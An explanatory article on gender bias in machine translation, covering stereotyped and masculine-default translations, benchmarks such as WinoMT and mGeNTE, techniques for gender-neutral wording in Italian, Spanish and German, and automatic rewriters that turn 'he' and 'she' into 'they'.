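# Gender-neutral wording and pronoun neutralisation against stereotyping in machine translation

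## Why machine translation has to choose a gender

Machine translation is the automatic translation of text between languages, by dedicated programs such as Google Translate and DeepL or by general-purpose language models such as GPT and Claude. Some languages require writers to specify a person's gender where others don't, so the software often has to add a detail that the original leaves out. For example, the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" means that somebody is a doctor. The pronoun "o" covers every kind of third person singular, as VentureBeat's *Google Translate now returns both feminine and masculine translations* explains, so the doctor may be a man, a woman or neither. English has no such all-purpose pronoun, so the translator must choose between "he is a doctor", "she is a doctor" and, with singular "they", "they are a doctor". Google Translate used to choose "he" for a doctor and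 "she" for a nurse in otherwise identical sentences, as Google engineer Johnson (2018) acknowledged in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*.

English can also be the vaguer of the two languages. "The citizens" doesn't indicate gender, but in Spanish it becomes either "los ciudadanos" or "las ciudadanas". The article and the noun both carry a gender, and adjectives describing the citizens usually have to match. By convention, the masculine plural is also used for mixed groups, so "los ciudadanos" can mean a group of men or the whole population.

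"O bir doktor" and "the citizens" are both examples of a gender-ambiguous source, a source sentence that doesn't indicate the gender of a person it mentions. A gender-neutral translation also leaves that gender unstated. How easy this is to do depends heavily on the target language.

### Genderless, notional and grammatical gender languages

*Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, sorts languages into three groups. Genderless languages, such as Turkish, mark gender only in a few basic words, mostly for relatives and forms of address. Notional gender languages, such as English, also have gendered pronouns and a few paired nouns like "actor" and "actress". In grammatical gender languages, such as Spanish, every noun belongs to a gender class, and articles, adjectives and some verb forms must agree with it. In the survey's example, the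 Turkish sentence "o iyi bir arkadaş" ("he/she is a good friend") does not mark gender. The English version marks it only in the pronoun, while the Spanish version marks it in the pronoun, article, adjective and noun.

The language groups are approximate. Written Chinese, for example, has separate characters for "he" and "she", but they are pronounced the same, and Chinese nouns for occupations have no gendered forms.

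Human translators face the same problem. Daphne du Maurier never reveals the gender of the cook in her novel *Rebecca*, and Savoldi and colleagues report that translators into five languages with grammatical gender made the cook either a man or a woman. But a human translator can notice that the gender is unspecified and try to work around it or ask the author. Ordinary translation software returns one fluent sentence, and a reader who doesn't know the source language can't tell that the gender in it was a guess.

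### Three errors that often run together

Stereotyping is choosing a gender because of a social association, such as "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. In *Examining Covert Gender Bias*, Ciora, Iren and Alikhani (2021) ran Turkish sentences like "o bir doktor" through four machine translators. They listed seventeen occupations for which at least three of the translators used "she", including registered nurse, beautician, makeup artist, housekeeping aide and bridal gown fitter.

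A masculine default uses a masculine form for any person whose gender is not given, whatever the context suggests, so it would make the nurse a man too. It is debatable whether this is an error in languages like Spanish, where the masculine is also the conventional form for a person of unknown gender. A defender of the convention can say that "el médico" for an unspecified doctor makes no claim about the doctor's gender. That defence depends on how readers understand such forms, and it doesn't work for English "he is a doctor", which most people now read as a statement about a man.

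Getting a stated gender wrong is a mistranslation. In "the doctor asked the nurse to help her", the doctor is a woman, so a Spanish translation with "el doctor" changes the meaning. The same error occurs in translations from German, where the noun itself can show the person's gender. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025) documents masculine translations of German text whose grammar clearly marks the person as a woman.

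The categories overlap in practice, because when a system overrides a gender given in the source, the cause is often a stereotype or a masculine default. But they need different fixes. A translation should keep any gender given in the source, since neutral wording would remove information the author included. If the source gives no gender, there is no correct one to recover, so making the system more accurate can't solve the problem.

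Non-binary people are neither men nor women, or not only one of these, so both "he" and "she" can misgender them, which means referring to them with a gender that is not theirs. Savoldi and colleagues count a system's failure to provide for non-binary people as a harm in its own right. Most tests of translation software can't detect this failure because they sort the output into masculine and feminine.

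### How a model arrives at "he"

A translation model writes a sentence piece by piece. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the source sentence and the words already produced, written P(next word | source, words so far). Beam search, a common search method, keeps a handful of the most probable partial sentences at each step and returns the most probable complete sentence among those it kept.

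Suppose that for sentences about doctors the model gives "he" a probability of 0.7 and "she" 0.3. Software that picked words at random in those proportions would write "she" in three translations out of ten. Software that always picks the most likely word would write "he" every time, turning a moderate skew in the probabilities into a total one in the output. Savoldi and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Roberts and others that beam search, unlike random sampling, leans towards the more frequent masculine pronouns in this way.

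The probabilities come from human-written text. Google Translate learned from hundreds of millions of translated examples on the web, and Kuczmarski (2018), in the company announcement *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate*, conceded that the system had replicated the biases in them. In Europarl, a widely used collection of speeches from the European Parliament, women speak only 30% of the sentences. Writers also introduce a subtler skew because they tend to mention a doctor's gender when she is a woman, which makes the word "doctor" on its own seem male. Savoldi and colleagues mention a corpus search that found 155 phrases such as "lady doctor" or "woman doctor", compared with 14 such as "male doctor".

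### What the first large tests found

In *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) put 1,019 occupations from US labour statistics into simple sentences like "he/she is an engineer" in twelve languages that leave the gender open, then had Google Translate translate them into English. The translations used a masculine pronoun 58.9% of the time, a feminine one 11.8% and a neutral one 15.9%; the researchers could not extract a pronoun from the rest. The feminine share was only 2.7% for translations from Turkish.

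The predominance of men in jobs such as engineering does not fully explain the software's choices, because women held on average 35.9% of the jobs on the list, three times their share of the pronouns. The gap is clearest in healthcare, where women made up 75% or more of the workforce in both branches, yet masculine pronouns outnumbered feminine ones by about two to one. The feminine share of pronouns was 23.3% in healthcare and 4.2% in science and engineering, which shows stereotyping in addition to a strong masculine default. The comparison is imperfect because American employment figures may not describe work in Turkey or Japan. For Hungarian, Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, addressed this problem by using job statistics from the United States and Hungary and a Hungarian survey of which jobs people see as masculine or feminine. Google's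 pronouns matched the perceptions more closely than the statistics.

Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, measured whether systems preserve a person's gender when the source does state it. Their test set, WinoMT, contains 3,888 English sentences. Each mentions two people by their roles, and nearly all include a "he" or "she" that refers to one of them. Half the gendered sentences fit the stereotype (a female nurse) and half go against it (a female doctor). The method translates each sentence, finds the translated word for the person in question and identifies its grammatical gender. Human judges agreed with the automatic result 87% of the time.

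The researchers tested six systems and eight target languages. Google Translate got the gender right in 53.1% of the Spanish sentences and 39.6% of the Italian ones. The best result was Microsoft Translator's 74.1% for German. Scores can fall below half because a translation with no detectable gender counts as wrong. Every system did better when the person's gender fitted the stereotype. When the researchers described the women in the sentences as "pretty" and the men as "handsome", Google's Spanish score rose by ten percentage points. The pronoun already showed the person's gender, so the adjective would not have helped a system that used the pronoun correctly.

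WinoMT became the standard test in the field. Its results are evidence about sentences that state the person's gender, though later writers often cite them as evidence about ambiguous sentences.

### Where the problem stands in 2026

Both can be studied in Turkish. In the proceedings of the *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies* (2026), Albayrak presents WinoTR, a Turkish adaptation of WinoMT with 4,752 sentences. A third of them give no gender. The rest contain the word for "man" or "woman", which either fits the stereotype of the job or contradicts it. Google Translate, DeepL and OpenAI's GPT-4o translated all the sentences into German and Spanish between May and July 2025.

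When the source gave no gender, 62.9% of the translations matched the stereotype. This figure understates the bias towards the masculine, because a system that made everybody a man would score only about 50% on an evenly divided list of jobs, and the output came close to doing that. Lawyers, doctors and mechanics came out masculine practically every time, and so did editors, tailors and writers, which the test classes as stereotypically female jobs. Albayrak also gives a feminine share of 17.3%. In the paper's text this is the share for stereotypically female jobs, while in the table it is the share for all the ambiguous sentences, but the masculine dominates on either reading. Where the source contradicted the stereotype, the translation still followed the stereotype in 50.7% of cases.

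The software could not reliably label about 43% of the translations. It also assigned the masculine when every method of matching words had failed, which may inflate the masculine count. The stereotypes come from the English original and may not be Turkish ones.

In a smaller, cleaner test in the same proceedings, Xu, Mendes and Hsu had eight systems translate Chinese sentences about 45 occupations into Portuguese in February and March 2026. A third of the occupations are mostly male, a third mostly female and a third mixed. For "I recently got acquainted with a [occupation]", the systems chose the masculine 86.1% of the time on average, and only one of the 360 translations left the gender open. If the systems had only followed stereotypes, at least a third of the people would have been women, so the masculine default again outweighs stereotyping.

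When the researchers added "and she is very meticulous" to the source, DeepL produced the feminine in only 24.4% of cases and Google Translate in 28.9%, while GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5 got every one right. Yet when the source did not state a gender, the same three language models translated between 82% and 91% of the people as men. Better models seem to be solving the problem of stated gender, at least in short sentences like these, while making almost no progress on unstated gender. However, the prompt told them to output only the translated text, so they had little room to offer alternatives or mention the ambiguity.

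Training can shift the default somewhat. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, replaced the pronouns in WinoMT with "they" and had three related models translate the sentences into Italian. Two of them used masculine forms about 85% of the time. The third, which had extra training on following translation instructions, used them 75% of the time. It is unclear why the extra training helped, and all three models are small by current standards.

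Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, tested translation from Basque, another genderless language. They adapted WinoMT into 1,827 Basque sentences, ran fifteen systems, including GPT-5, into Spanish and all but one into French, and compared the results with official employment figures for the Basque Country. All the systems favoured the masculine. Women hold 96.5% of housekeeping jobs there, but the systems made housekeepers masculine about 24 times as often as the share of men would predict. Nurse was the only occupation that several models translated mostly as feminine. The systems' choices partly matched real employment patterns, with a correlation that reached 0.49 for GPT-5 into Spanish, but the whole distribution was shifted towards men. For translation from Spanish or English into Basque, which requires no choice of gender, Murillo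 and colleagues found only small and mostly insignificant differences in quality between sentences about men and sentences about women.

### Where one can intervene

Developers can change the training data, the output or the user interface. They can change the data by, for instance, adding copies of sentences with the genders swapped, or by pronoun neutralisation, which replaces "he" and "she" with a pronoun that marks no gender. To change the output, they leave the model as it is and pass its translation to a gender rewriter, a program that produces a feminine, masculine or neutral version, such as one with singular "they". Changes to the interface involve the user. Google Translate began in 2018 to show a feminine and a masculine version of some translations, and Fairslator, a tool by Michal Měchura that the workshop proceedings also describe, detects the ambiguity and asks the user to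 resolve it. Manna and colleagues judge that the older remedies, including rewriting and data changes, have worked only in part and are hard to scale up to modern systems. One practical advantage of rewriters and interfaces is that people outside the company can build them, as Měchura did, without access to the model or its training data.

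## The case for neutral wording when the source gives no gender

When a source gives no gender, the most direct remedy for stereotyping is a translation that gives none either. Piergentili, Fucci and colleagues (2023) proposed this as a goal for translation software in *Gender Neutralization for an Inclusive Machine Translation*, with examples from English into Italian.

One reason for neutral wording is accuracy. "The citizens" can be any mix of people, but the Italian "le cittadine" means only women, so a translator who writes it adds a claim that may be false. *Gender, names and other mysteries* (Saunders and Olsen, 2023) also describes the problem as a translation that implies a gender with no basis in the source. Inventing a gender is the same kind of mistake as inventing an age or nationality, which an editor would remove.

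Fairness is another reason to use neutral wording. A guess can misgender a person or repeat a stereotype, and a masculine plural can leave women out. Neutral wording avoids these problems, and it covers non-binary people even when the software has no information about their gender. It also needs only standard words and grammar, unlike the new pronouns and endings that some non-binary people use.

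A wrong guess about gender can make a translation false, as when it calls a male doctor "la dottoressa". A sceptic can object that grammar forces translators to add details all the time. An Italian translator must choose between the familiar "tu" and the polite "Lei" for "you", for example, and nobody calls that inaccurate. However, a misjudged "Lei" only gets the tone wrong. The accuracy argument is weaker against a conventional masculine such as "i dottori" ("the doctors"), which its defenders read as neutral, than against "le infermiere" ("the female nurses").

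### A rule with two sides

Piergentili and colleagues propose that a translation should leave out a person's gender if the source doesn't establish it and keep it if the source does. For example, "Even the lead singer herself abandoned the project" stays feminine in Italian. Pronouns, titles such as "Mrs" and words such as "lady" count as evidence of gender. So does information from outside the text, such as being told who is speaking. First names don't count because they are unreliable. Andrea, for example, is typically a man's name in Italy and a woman's in Germany.

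Masculine words in the source complicate the rule. In "more commonly men", from a sentence about a medical condition, "men" refers specifically to males, so a neutral translation would lose the point. "The fishermen" may include women, and Piergentili and colleagues recommend neutral wording in such doubtful cases too, translating it as "le persone che pescavano" ("the people who were fishing"). This recommendation rests more on fairness than on accuracy, since the Italian masculine "i pescatori" is similarly vague. They make an exception for speakers who describe themselves, translating "when I was a freshman" with a masculine noun because they assume people choose such words deliberately. That assumption is doubtful, because American women call themselves freshmen too.

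*Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) presents mGeNTE, a test collection that shows why translations should keep a stated gender. For each of four target languages (Italian, Spanish, German and Greek), it has 1,500 English sentences from the European Parliament. Half of them state a gender and half don't, so the test can catch software that neutralises too much or too little. mGeNTE extends GeNTE, an English–Italian collection introduced in *Hi Guys or Hi Folks?* (Piergentili and others, 2023).

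For comparison, professional translators also wrote neutral versions of sentences that do state a gender. One speaker said that "we women" suffer most in war zones. An Italian translator changed this to "people like me", and two German translators wrote only "we", so their sentences were no longer about women. Another sentence mentioned a politician's sister. One Italian translator described her as somebody "closely related" to the politician, and the other two produced no neutral version. Removing a gender that the source states is called over-neutralisation, and it misrepresents the source just as guessing an unstated gender does.

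### What institutions recommend

Many institutions already ask their own writers to avoid unnecessary gender. The European Parliament adopted guidelines in 2008 and updated them in 2018 for all the EU's official languages. The European Commission's translation service included a section on gender-neutral language in its English style guide in 1998, according to *The Directorate-General for Translation's gender-neutral English guidelines (1998-2022)* (2023). Swiss federal authorities have a legal duty to pay attention to gender-fair wording, as the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Geschlechtergerechte Sprache* (2023) explains.

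The European Parliament's advice resembles the two-sided rule. In its non-binding guidance, *Gender-Neutral Language in the European Parliament*, the Parliament (2018) asks writers to avoid the generic masculine as far as possible, but to use gendered terms for known individuals, especially in grammatical gender languages. Under this guidance, translators must respect an author's deliberate choice of a gendered word.

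These guidelines support neutral wording less firmly than the title suggests. The Parliament uses "gender-neutral language" as an umbrella term for any fair wording, including wording that names both genders. It considers creating widely accepted neutral forms from existing words "almost impossible" in languages such as Italian and German. It notes the growing use of feminine job titles and of double forms such as "tutti i consiglieri e tutte le consigliere" ("all the male and female councillors"). Piergentili and colleagues compared 15 English guidelines with 15 Italian ones and found that the Italian ones tended to address only women and men. The researchers set aside the advice to name both genders because it leaves out non-binary people.

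Piergentili and colleagues also go further than the European Parliament in places. The Italian edition of the Parliament's guidelines, *La neutralità di genere nel linguaggio usato al Parlamento europeo* (2018), accepts the idiom "a passo d'uomo" ("at a man's pace") for "at walking pace", but the researchers would change it to "a passo di persona" ("at a person's pace"). The Parliament also still allows the generic masculine in legislation and in some descriptive texts, where double forms would make the sentence cumbersome.

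### Ways to leave gender out

Several techniques depend on the difference between a noun's grammatical gender and a person's gender. In Italian, "persona" ("person") is always feminine and "membro" ("member") is always masculine, whoever they refer to. An adjective that agrees with "persona" is also feminine, but its ending doesn't indicate the person's gender.

Collective nouns name a body instead of its members. "I docenti" ("the teachers") becomes "il personale docente" ("the teaching staff"), and "i magistrati" becomes "la magistratura" ("the judiciary"). For "your neighbors will thank you", Piergentili and colleagues suggest "il vostro vicinato vi ringrazierà" ("your neighbourhood will thank you"). For German, *EFSZ-Leitlinien für eine inklusive Sprache im Deutschen*, guidelines from the ECML, a European centre for language education, recommend "Schulleitung" ("school management") for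 a head teacher. Collective nouns are compact, but they don't suit sentences about individuals. For example, "la magistratura" can't replace "judge" in a sentence about someone marrying a judge.

Phrases with "person" are more flexible. "I miei colleghi" ("my colleagues") can become "le persone con cui lavoro" ("the people I work with"). But these phrases are longer, and the repetition becomes obvious when a sentence mentions several groups.

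Epicene nouns have one form for both genders. "Insegnante" ("teacher") can replace the masculine "professore", but this only helps if the words around it are neutral too. "Il professore è tenuto a rispondere" ("the professor must answer") becomes "l'insegnante è tenuto a rispondere", where the shortened article no longer shows a gender but "tenuto" is still masculine. "Ogni collega" ("each colleague") works better because "ogni" has the same form for both genders. German has an advantage because its articles and adjectives don't distinguish gender in the plural, so writers can replace "Lehrer" with plural participles such as "Lehrende" ("those who teach").

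In Italian, a short clause with "chi" ("whoever") can replace a masculine noun. For example, an insurance policy can be payable "da chi fruisce" ("by whoever uses" the service) instead of "dal fruitore" ("by the user"). German can similarly use "alle, die" ("all who") instead of the masculine "jeder, der" ("everyone who").

Passive and impersonal constructions drop the person. "Il richiedente presenta la domanda" ("the applicant submits the application") becomes "la domanda va presentata" ("the application must be submitted"). The European Parliament advises Italian writers to limit passives because they can be ambiguous, and in this example the reader no longer learns who must submit the application. On a form, an imperative such as "allega un documento" ("attach a document") avoids that problem by addressing the reader.

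When no substitution works, the writer has to rephrase. "I have never been there" is normally "non sono mai stato" from a man and "non sono mai stata" from a woman. Piergentili and colleagues offer "non ho mai messo piede lì" ("I have never set foot there"), which is the same for any speaker but more colourful than the original. They expect informal text to be harder, because the standard techniques come from administrative writing. Family words are particularly difficult. One possible replacement they list for "figlio" or "figlia" ("son" or "daughter") is "persona che si è concepita o adottata" ("person whom one has conceived or adopted"), which nobody would say in casual conversation.

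### One sentence in nine neutral versions

The table compares the techniques on one sentence from mGeNTE, "Pensioners are in favour of strengthening criminal law". Three professional translators per language each wrote a neutral version, and the table shows only how they translated "Pensioners".

| Language | Masculine original | Neutral version | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | I pensionati | Le persone pensionate | pensioned people |
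| Italian | | Chi percepisce una pensione | whoever receives a pension |
| Italian | | Le persone in pensione | people in retirement |
| Spanish | Los pensionistas | Hay pensionistas que | there are pensioners who |
| Spanish | | Quienes reciben pensiones | those who receive pensions |
| Spanish | | Las personas pensionistas | pensioner people |
| German | Die Rentner | Die Menschen in Rente | the people in retirement |
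| German | | Die Personen im Ruhestand | the persons in retirement |
| German | | Pensionierte Menschen | pensioned people |

The Italian versions use three or four words where the masculine uses two. "Le persone in pensione" is ordinary Italian, while "le persone pensionate" sounds more administrative. "Chi percepisce una pensione" emphasises income rather than retirement, and can include a disabled person of working age. It also takes a singular verb.

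In Spanish, "pensionistas" is the same for men and women, and only the article "los" is masculine. The translator can't simply delete the article, because Spanish does not normally allow a sentence to begin with a bare "pensionistas" as its subject. "Hay pensionistas que" is grammatical, but it means only that some pensioners are in favour, whereas the source is about pensioners in general. "Las personas pensionistas" keeps the meaning but is heavy, and "quienes reciben pensiones" is accurate but formal.

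"Die Menschen in Rente" is natural German but two words longer than the original, and "die Personen im Ruhestand" is equally long and sounds more official. "Pensionierte Menschen" adds no words, but in Germany it suggests retired civil servants, who receive a "Pension", while most other retirees receive a "Rente".

Neutral wording makes a whole text only modestly longer. For the 750 GeNTE sentences that give no gender, the masculine or feminine translations average 24.66 words and the neutral ones 26.95, an increase of about 9%. A more serious problem, as the Spanish example suggests, is that a translator who avoids one unsupported claim can introduce another.

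The variety in the table is typical. For each language, three translators neutralised the same 200 sentences, and Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues report that all three chose identical wording in only 9.3% of cases in German, 11% in Spanish, 13.5% in Italian and 14.9% in Greek. The translators were supposed to change only the gendered words, so the differences come from the neutral wording. However, half of the sentences state a gender, and these are often awkward to neutralise, which may have lowered agreement.

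"Pensioners" has an obvious masculine translation in each of these languages, but no equally obvious neutral one. Writers can therefore choose what suits the context, but software has no settled pattern to learn. In *Hi Guys or Hi Folks?*, a linguist who checked the Italian versions found 11 places where even professional translators had overlooked a masculine article. The translators also struggled with "deputato" ("member of parliament"). The linguist proposed "persona deputata" ("deputed person"), a phrase few Italian voters would recognise.

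### Whether readers accept it

Before building GeNTE, its creators surveyed potential users of translation software online in April 2023. They recruited through targeted emails and social media and received 98 eligible responses from adults with advanced Italian and at least upper-intermediate English. Participants saw seven English sentences from EU documents, each with a gendered and a neutral Italian translation, and said which they preferred or whether the two were equally good. They preferred the neutral version in 42.5% of answers and the gendered one in 21%, and judged them equivalent in 36.5%.

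Participants did not object much to longer sentences, but they were less keen on short neutral substitutes that changed the meaning or tone. This suggests that careful rephrasing is often better than a quick swap of nouns. Participants also favoured neutral language more in formal situations than in informal ones.

The figures are weak evidence about Italian readers as a whole. Most participants had a master's degree, the largest age group was 24 to 35, and 57 of the 98 described themselves as women. Participants volunteered knowing the survey would inform research on inclusive translation, and the researchers suspect that support for inclusive language influenced the answers. Only one participant identified as non-binary, so the survey can't show what non-binary readers prefer. A professional linguist wrote the neutral versions, and participants judged them one sentence at a time. They might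 be less patient with a clumsy machine version, or with "le persone" in every line of a long document.

Even specialists disagree about which neutral translations are acceptable. In *A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation* (Savoldi, Piergentili and colleagues, 2024), three Italian experts, all co-authors of the paper, rated neutral translations written by GPT-4. They almost always agreed on whether a sentence was neutral, but their agreement on whether it was acceptable was only 0.48, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. In a sentence about murdered "journalists and human rights activists", GPT-4 wrote "people working in journalism" and "people active in the defence of human rights". Two experts had reservations about the repeated "people". The third rejected the sentence, partly because somebody can work in journalism without being a journalist,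 so accuracy can also be an argument against neutral wording.

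## How a finished translation is rewritten in neutral form

A gender rewriter takes a finished translation and changes only the words that show a person's gender. *GATE X-E* (Rarrick, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google came to prefer this approach after its first system, which translated the source separately for each gender, struggled to produce masculine and feminine versions that differed only in gender. A rewriter starts from a single translation, so it can leave the rest of the wording unchanged.

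English is the easiest language to rewrite neutrally, because so few of its words show gender. Even so, a simple search-and-replace goes wrong quickly.

### Turning "he" and "she" into "they"

Some pronouns are difficult to replace because they have two neutral counterparts. "Her" becomes "their" in "this is her pen" but "them" in "this pen belongs to her". "His" becomes "their" before a noun and "theirs" on its own. Verbs are also difficult, because "she knows" has to become "they know" while verbs with other subjects stay the same.

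Sun, Webster and colleagues (2021), in *They, Them, Theirs*, wrote an algorithm that handles both. Their own example, "His dream is to be a fireman when he grows up", shows how it works:

1. A search for fixed patterns replaces the words that have only one neutral form. "He" becomes "they" and "fireman" becomes "firefighter", which gives "His dream is to be a firefighter when they grows up".
2. A dependency parser, a program that works out which subject belongs to which verb, analyses the original sentence. The subject of "grows" is "he", so the algorithm changes the verb to "grow". The subject of "is" is "dream", so "is" stays.
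3. For "his", the algorithm writes out both candidates, "Their dream is..." and "Theirs dream is...". GPT-2, a language model from 2019, scores each complete sentence, and the algorithm keeps the one with the lower perplexity.

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a sentence of N words it is exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(word | earlier words)), so it is lower when the words are more probable. "Theirs dream" is very improbable, so the algorithm picks "Their dream is to be a firefighter when they grow up". It chooses between "them" and "their" as the replacement for "her" in the same way.

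The researchers then used the algorithm to create training data for a neural network. They started with 100 million Wikipedia sentences and kept the 15 million that contained either masculine or feminine pronouns but not both. The algorithm rewrote each sentence, and the network learned to turn the original into the rewritten version. They also added gender-swapped copies and included pairs that needed no change, about 30% of the total, so that the network would learn when to leave a sentence alone. They hoped the network would handle unfamiliar sentences better than the algorithm and do the whole job in one step.

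Both versions were tested on 500 hand-checked pairs of gendered and neutral sentences. The sentences came in equal numbers from Twitter, Reddit, news articles, film quotes and jokes, with masculine and feminine pronouns equally represented. The main measure was the word error rate, the number of words one would have to substitute, insert or delete to reach the correct version, divided by the number of words in that version. Leaving the sentences untouched gave an error rate of 12.40%, or about one word in eight. The algorithm reduced this to 0.63% and the neural network to 0.99%.

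The network's higher error rate is a little misleading, because nearly half of its mistakes involved emojis, stray spaces and other rare characters, whereas nearly three-quarters of the algorithm's mistakes were in pronouns and verbs. The algorithm turned "She sings in the shower and dances in the dark" into "They sing in the shower and dances in the dark" because the parser had analysed "dances" incorrectly. The network got this sentence right, even though it was trained on the algorithm's output. Both made more mistakes on feminine sentences, partly because "her" is ambiguous and partly because about 70% of the gendered Wikipedia sentences were masculine.

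Sun and colleagues intended their rewriter only for sentences about one person and warn against using it on general text. This seriously limits its use in translation, because ordinary text often mentions two or more people.

### The NeuTral Rewriter and a failed reproduction

In *NeuTral Rewriter*, Vanmassenhove, Emmery and Shterionov (2021) followed the same plan with different tools. Their rules use grammatical analysis to choose between "them" and "their", and a grammar checker repairs the verbs. They ran these rules on 2.26 million Reddit sentences and trained a neural network on the results.

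Vanmassenhove and colleagues tested the rules and the network on 3,167 artificial sentences about people in various occupations, 500 lines from film subtitles and 500 sentences from Reddit. The word error rates on these sets were 0.06%, 0.45% and 0.52% for the rules, and 0.00%, 0.18% and 0.02% for the network. In total, the network made 14 errors and the rules made 88. One typical error of the rules was expanding "he's" to "he is" when it meant "he has", so that "He's worked" became "They are worked". The error rates are lower than those of Sun and colleagues, but the tests were different. Vanmassenhove and colleagues had asked for the other team's test set but did not receive it.

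Rarrick and colleagues at Microsoft later tried the neural model and could not reproduce its results on its own test data. They give no figures or explanation, so readers cannot tell whether the problem was the model or how they ran it.

Other evidence suggests that the method is sound. In *Exploiting Biased Models to De-bias Text*, Amrhein, Schottmann and colleagues (2023) rescored the NeuTral Rewriter's outputs after correcting the test sets and removing grammar corrections unrelated to gender. The error rates rose to 0.09%, 0.43% and 0.75%, so the original scores had somewhat understated the errors, but the new rates were still below 1%. Amrhein and colleagues also combined the rules from both projects and trained a new network on the output. Its error rates were 0.05%, 0.30% and 0.46%.

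Microsoft had more success with the rules of Sun and colleagues. On new sentences in which only pronouns showed gender, the rules got 94.4% to 96.2% of sentences exactly right, depending on the source language. Their word error rate was only 0.53% to 0.65%, in line with the original result, but about one sentence in twenty still contained a mistake.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, got more sentences exactly right than the rules did, scoring 96.8% to 98.9% with five examples in its prompt. When it failed, however, it often made changes that weren't requested, such as replacing "have" with "had" when it rewrote "I have never heard of him" as "I had never heard of them". As a result, its word error rate was higher than the rules' for three of the four source languages.

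### Why a rewriter must also read the source

All the rewriters described so far use only the English text. This is usually safe if the source language has no gendered pronouns and the translation shows gender only in its pronouns, because the translator must then have added any "he" or "she". For example, a rewriter can change "She gave him her umbrella" to "They gave them their umbrella" without using the Turkish source, although the result is hard to follow.

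There are rare exceptions even here. *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* (Rarrick, Naik and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the Microsoft paper, gives a Turkish sentence about a man playing the piano while a woman watches television. If the reader already knows who they are, a translator can reasonably write "He plays piano while she watches tv", using pronouns that carry the genders stated in the source.

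Gendered nouns such as "sister" cause problems much more often. The Turkish sentence "Kardeşine ziyarete gelip gelmeyeceğini sordu" can be translated as "He asked his sister if she would visit". But "kardeş" means a sibling of any gender, and the person asking has no stated gender either, so a faithful neutral version is "They asked their sibling if they would visit".

Adding the word "kız" ("girl") before "kardeşine" makes the sibling a sister. The English translation can still be "He asked his sister if she would visit", but "sister" and "she" now have to stay, so the correct neutral version is "They asked their sister if she would visit". A program given only the English gets the same input in both cases, so it can't produce the correct neutral version for both.

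Even with access to the Turkish, a program must find the Turkish word behind "sister" and check whether that word shows gender. It must also work out that "she" refers to the sister, while "he" and "his" refer to the person asking.

### How well GPT-4 did

GATE X-E is a collection of sentences designed to test the rewriting of translations in gender-neutral form. It covers translation into English from Turkish (1,429 sentences), Hungarian (1,308), Finnish (1,832) and Persian (1,259). The sentences and their translations come from existing collections, including parliamentary debates, TED talks and film subtitles. Native speakers of the source languages with advanced degrees in linguistics or a related field wrote the alternative versions of the translations. They omitted the neutral version if English had no common word for it. "Nibling", for instance, is a neutral word for a niece or nephew,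 but few people use it.

Depending on the language, between a fifth and just over a quarter of the sentences mention only people whose gender the source states. A rewriter should return these unchanged, so they test for over-neutralisation.

Rarrick and colleagues gave GPT-4 both the source and the translation. They instructed it to list the people in the English sentence, find the matching words in the source and check whether those words show gender. They then had it write neutral, feminine and masculine versions, which an application could show to the user side by side. The prompt included three worked examples for each source language. They also instructed GPT-4 to treat first names as showing no gender and not to assume that couples are heterosexual, since a reference to somebody's wife doesn't prove that the person is a man.

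An answer counted as correct only if it matched the human version exactly. A correct rewrite often changes only one or two words of the original, so a missed pronoun would barely raise the word error rate. The table gives the share of correct neutral rewrites. The ranges cover translations that originally used feminine forms, masculine forms or a mixture.

| Source language | Only pronouns show gender | Gendered nouns involved | Should stay unchanged |
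|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 0.98–0.99 | 0.45–0.63 | 0.80 |
| Finnish | 0.97–0.98 | 0.53–0.57 | 0.88 |
| Hungarian | 0.97–0.99 | 0.56–0.76 | 0.84 |
| Persian | 0.96–0.98 | 0.54–0.58 | 0.53 |

GPT-4 had almost no trouble with pronouns, but its success rate fell to between 45% and 76% when nouns were involved. Strict scoring explains part of the drop. Many of the Finnish sentences are from the European Parliament, and the human version of these replaced "Mr President" with "Honored President". GPT-4 wrote "Honorable President" or "Chairperson", which counted as wrong.

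Most of the drop seems to be real, at least for Turkish, where one of the annotators classified every mismatch. When a sentence needed rewriting, GPT-4 mostly changed too little. Of the 381 errors in neutral rewrites with gendered nouns, 51.9% were nouns it should have changed and didn't, 38.6% were pronouns it missed, and only about 9% were unnecessary changes.

GPT-4 neutralised some sentences that needed no rewriting. A typical result was "the man has something under their coat", in which GPT-4 correctly kept "man" but neutralised the pronoun that referred to him. If the test had accepted such sentences, the scores in the last column would have risen to 0.91 for Persian, 0.92 for Turkish and 0.95 for Finnish and Hungarian. Accepting them would be generous, because although the person is still identified as a man, the coat now appears to belong to somebody else. A later section considers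 how such wording affects readers. In about a third of these errors in Turkish, GPT-4 changed a noun instead, for example from "man" to "person", which removes the gender altogether.

These figures are for an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The 2026 Chinese–Portuguese test suggests that newer models may do better, although its sentences were much simpler. The English sentences in GATE X-E are also human translations, whereas a rewriter in everyday use would have to deal with the translation software's other mistakes.

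### Using a biased translator to train a German rewriter

Rules are much harder to write for languages with grammatical gender than for English. German "Leiter", for example, can mean a leader or a ladder, and a rewriter should change the word only when it means a leader. A rule would need to tell people from objects.

Amrhein and colleagues avoided the problem by collecting German sentences from the web that already used gender-fair forms and producing a biased version of each. They then trained the network to turn the biased version back into the human-written original. Because the original writers had used gender-fair forms only in words for people, the network could learn from the examples to distinguish those words, such as "leaders", from words for objects, such as "ladders".

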